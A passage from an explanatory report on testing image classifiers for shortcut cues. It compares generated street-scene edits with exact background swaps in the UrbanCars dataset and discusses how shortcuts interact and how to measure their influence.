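where c is the concept, s is the part of the scene to change, d is the direction of the change and τ is a template that limits what the editor may do. For example, c could be greenery, s the area near an entrance, and d "add". The template forbids changes to the viewpoint, the lighting and other objects.

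A vision-language model proposed five edits for each scene, and Qwen-Image-Edit carried them out. GPT-5.4 then compared each edited picture with the original and checked whether:

- it still showed the same place;
- the main change was at or near the intended spot;
- it looked realistic;
- the change was recognisably the one requested.

Tang and Law let the editor try each edit up to five times and kept the first attempt that passed. They did not use the safety score to choose, so the selection cannot favour adversarial edits.

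Of the 250 proposed edits, 177 passed. The other 73 all failed the check for the requested change. In 45, nothing had visibly changed at the intended spot, and 25 had changed other parts of the scene. In one picture from Abuja, the editor had put shrubs on the wrong side of the road. None of the rejected edits showed a different place.

A separate model scored the originals and the approved edits from 0 to 10 for how safe from crime the street looks. It was trained on people's choices between two street photographs. The table gives the average change in this score for each kind of edit with at least eight approved examples.

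| Edit | Approved edits | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint a crosswalk | 15 | +0.77 | 0.26 to 1.26 |
| Add greenery | 32 | +0.65 | 0.24 to 1.07 |
| Repaint lane markings | 30 | +0.49 | 0.05 to 0.93 |
| Clean a surface | 38 | +0.35 | 0.03 to 0.68 |
| Remove litter | 25 | +0.30 | −0.13 to 0.74 |
| Repair lighting | 8 | −0.23 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| Prune trees | 14 | −0.25 | −0.95 to 0.45 |
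| All approved edits | 177 | +0.37 | 0.20 to 0.54 |

Adding greenery raised the predicted safety score, and pruning trees lowered it slightly on average. Tang and Law suggest that the scoring model may simply rate greener streets as safer, whether or not overgrown trees block people's view. The direction of both results fits this idea, but the interval for pruning also includes a moderate increase.

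Some of the 0.65 may also come from the editor. If Qwen-Image-Edit makes every street look slightly cleaner or sharper, the scoring model could give higher scores whatever the instruction was. Because some averages are negative, a constant boost can't explain all the results, but it could still inflate the figure for greenery. A placebo edit would help separate the editor's effect from that of greenery.

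The average change over all edits also differed between cities. It was +0.74 in Santiago, +0.70 in San Francisco and +0.40 in Amsterdam, but close to zero in Singapore and −0.14 in Abuja. This is weak evidence about the cities themselves, because each city had ten scenes and a different mix of edits.

Tang and Law do not claim to have measured what makes people feel safe. Nobody has validated their scoring model on edited pictures, so they use its scores to choose which edits to show to people in a later study. They also do not claim that the effects of several edits add up, or that every pixel outside the intended area stayed the same.

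The study shows the office that an editor can add a little greenery to images of many real streets, and that at least one model of street scenes responds to it. It provides little evidence about a row of mature trees, because the instructions were to make the smallest plausible change and no edit removed the trees from a street. A street can also look safer without looking more rural.

### Cars on city and country backgrounds

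UrbanCars has less realistic pictures, but Li and colleagues know exactly what is in each one because they made it by pasting a car and a smaller object onto a background. The classifier has to decide whether the car is an "urban" type, such as a sedan or hatchback, or a "country" type, such as a truck or van. The backgrounds are city scenes such as alleys and crosswalks, or country scenes such as forest and field roads. The objects include fire hydrants and stop signs for the city, and cows and horses for the country.

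In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, so either one is a useful shortcut. In the test pictures, each matches the car type only half the time.

With compositing, researchers choose which car, object and background go together, so they know the correct answer. They can replace a forest road with an alley without changing any pixel of the car or the object, and the correct label stays the same because the car is the same. They don't need a generator to fill in what was behind the car or a network to check whether the edit worked. Both versions contain pasted edges, so an effect of those edges on the classifier is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the background.

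In real street photographs, a pickup truck on a farm track may differ from one in a city in its age, its dirt and the camera angle, as well as its background. When the researchers choose the background independently of the car, comparing pictures with city and country backgrounds comes close to an intervention, even without two versions of every picture.

Li and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on these pictures. Its accuracy was 97.6% when the groups had the same proportions as in training. It fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background clashed with the car, by 11.2 when only the object did, and by 69.2 when both did. The table shows the accuracies after these drops. The first accuracy follows from the other figures.

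| Picture | Share of training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match the car | 90.25% | About 99% |
| Only the background clashes | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Only the object clashes | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Both clash | 0.25% | 28.4% |

When the car and the background clashed, the network did much worse than guessing, so it relied mostly on the background rather than the car. It also learned the background first. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background type in 82.6% of the validation images and the object type in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%.

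The size of the problem depends on the network and how it was trained. In *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026), normally trained networks averaged 47.7% accuracy on the worst combination of car, background and object. The corresponding figure in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) was 20.0%. A published result for one classifier is therefore a poor guide to how strongly another will rely on the same shortcut, even when both were trained on the same pictures.

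### Shortcuts that support each other

The drop of 69.2 points is far larger than the sum of the two separate drops. As in the example with trees and tower blocks, effects that add in log-odds can look like an interaction in probabilities. In an invented example, the car adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the correct label, the background adds 1.2 if it matches and subtracts 1.2 if it clashes, and the object adds or subtracts 1.0 in the same way.

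| Picture | Log-odds of the correct label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both match | 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 3.7 | 0.98 |
| Background clashes | 1.5 − 1.2 + 1.0 = 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Object clashes | 1.5 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Both clash | 1.5 − 1.2 − 1.0 = −0.7 | 0.33 |

Either shortcut can mislead the network without changing its answer, because the car and the other shortcut outvote it. Together they outvote the car.

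Alavi proves that a rule of this kind holds in a simplified linear model, and finds it accurate for a deep network that tells cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts, such as a coloured border. The next experiment is more worrying for the office. It used eight shortcuts that all pointed to the same label, and changing one of them rarely altered the network's answer. A test based on changes in the predicted label found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, while a test based on changes in the raw score found all eight.

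Vegetation could easily be one of several such cues. A rural street may have trees, low houses, a narrow road and few signs, and the classifier might keep the label "rural" with any three of these. If so, a flip rate of zero when trees are removed would be poor evidence that the classifier ignores them, but the change in log-odds could still reveal their influence.

Removing one shortcut can also make another more harmful. Li and colleagues tried training methods that discourage a network from using the background. With one of them, GroupDRO, the drop in accuracy for a clashing background shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop for a clashing object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. Alavi suggests that the second drop grew because a matching background no longer compensated for the clashing object. This is simpler than the other possible explanation, that the network came to rely more on the object.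 In the invented example, a network that ignores the background has log-odds of 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 when the object clashes, so the probability of the correct label falls from 0.85 to 0.62, although the object counts for no more than before. If the office retrains its classifier to ignore trees, it should therefore also retest road surfaces and buildings.

### Swapping the background under the same car

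Wang and Lu used UrbanCars to make matched pairs, in which they removed or replaced one shortcut and kept the car the same. They wanted to know how far into the network a background still acts through its own part of the picture. For each layer, they ran the network on the original picture but took the activations in the background area from the other picture of the pair. They then measured how much of the change in score this reproduced:

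W = (original score − score after the replacement) / (original score − score of the other picture)

Suppose the raw score for the predicted label is 4.0 with a country background and 1.0 with a city background. If replacing the activations at one layer gives a score of 1.6, then W = (4.0 − 1.6)/(4.0 − 1.0) = 0.8, so most of the background's effect still passes through the background's own area at that layer.

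W was high in the early layers and then usually fell sharply. With ResNet-50, it fell to a low level and stayed there in 86.2% of the UrbanCars pairs, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network. By then, the background's influence had spread to activations elsewhere in the picture. Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which the shortcut clearly affected the score, so the 86.2% doesn't measure how often backgrounds matter.

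By the late layers, the trees' influence may already have spread to the activations for the road and houses, so blanking the late activations where the trees stand could leave the score almost unchanged. This gives the office a reason to edit the photograph instead, because that changes what every layer receives. The same spread is a reason to be cautious with Grad-CAM heatmaps, which usually come from a late layer.

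Wang and Lu also measured accuracy after software removed the shortcut from the picture. Averaged over two networks, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 47.7% to 63.8%, but accuracy on pictures where the shortcuts matched the car fell from 98.3% to 90.7%. Relying on the shortcuts had led the networks to some right answers as well as wrong ones. If the office's classifier becomes less accurate when trees are removed, that alone would not show that trees are a legitimate basis for its decisions.

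### How generated edits compare with exact swaps

Composited pictures can be edited exactly, so they can be used to judge how well a generator makes the same edits. Alavi trained classifiers on edited pictures so that the classifiers would not rely on shortcuts. Accuracy on the worst combination in UrbanCars rose from 20.0% to 94.1% with exact swaps of backgrounds and objects, but only to 72.0% with edits from an inpainting model.

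The main problem was that the inpainting model often failed to change the background. Of the edits that a vision-language model checked and accepted, only 14% to 43% had changed the type of background. Damage to the main object was rare, at no more than 0.3%, so checking only for unwanted changes would have missed the main problem.

Failed edits can make a classifier's strong dependence on a feature look weak. Suppose that changing the background lowers a classifier's score by 0.40, but only 30% of the edits change it and the rest have no effect. The average measured drop is then 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12. The editor in Tang and Law is newer and may fail less often, but their study also relied on a vision-language model to approve the edits. The pixel counts and human ratings that the office uses to find unwanted changes would also reveal edits that failed to remove the trees.

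Alavi also found that the choice of placebo matters. The first version of the test used irrelevant pixel changes as its baseline, and it wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits (such as replacing a background with another of the same type) as evidence of a shortcut. When such same-type replacements became the baseline, the test flagged none. This further supports repainting trees as trees in the office's placebo.

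### A background contains more than vegetation

A forest road has more vegetation than an alley, but the two backgrounds also differ in their buildings, road surface, light and openness. Swapping one for the other changes all of these at once, so the drop of 15.3 points in the UrbanCars results could come from any of them, or from several together. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *MAVias* about the dataset's single label for rural backgrounds. When they ran an image-tagging model on one UrbanCars picture, it returned separate tags for "path", "tree", "forest", "lush" and "park".

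Researchers could use the same method to build a dataset for vegetation. They could take street photographs without trees, label them urban or rural by population density, and paste trees into 95% of the rural ones and 5% of the urban ones. After training a classifier on these images, they could measure the exact effect of adding the same trees to new photographs. They could then remove the trees with an inpainting model and compare the results with the original photographs, which show what the trees covered. Nobody appears to have published such a dataset, so it is still unknown how closely a generator's estimate of the effect of trees on a rural score would match the true effect.
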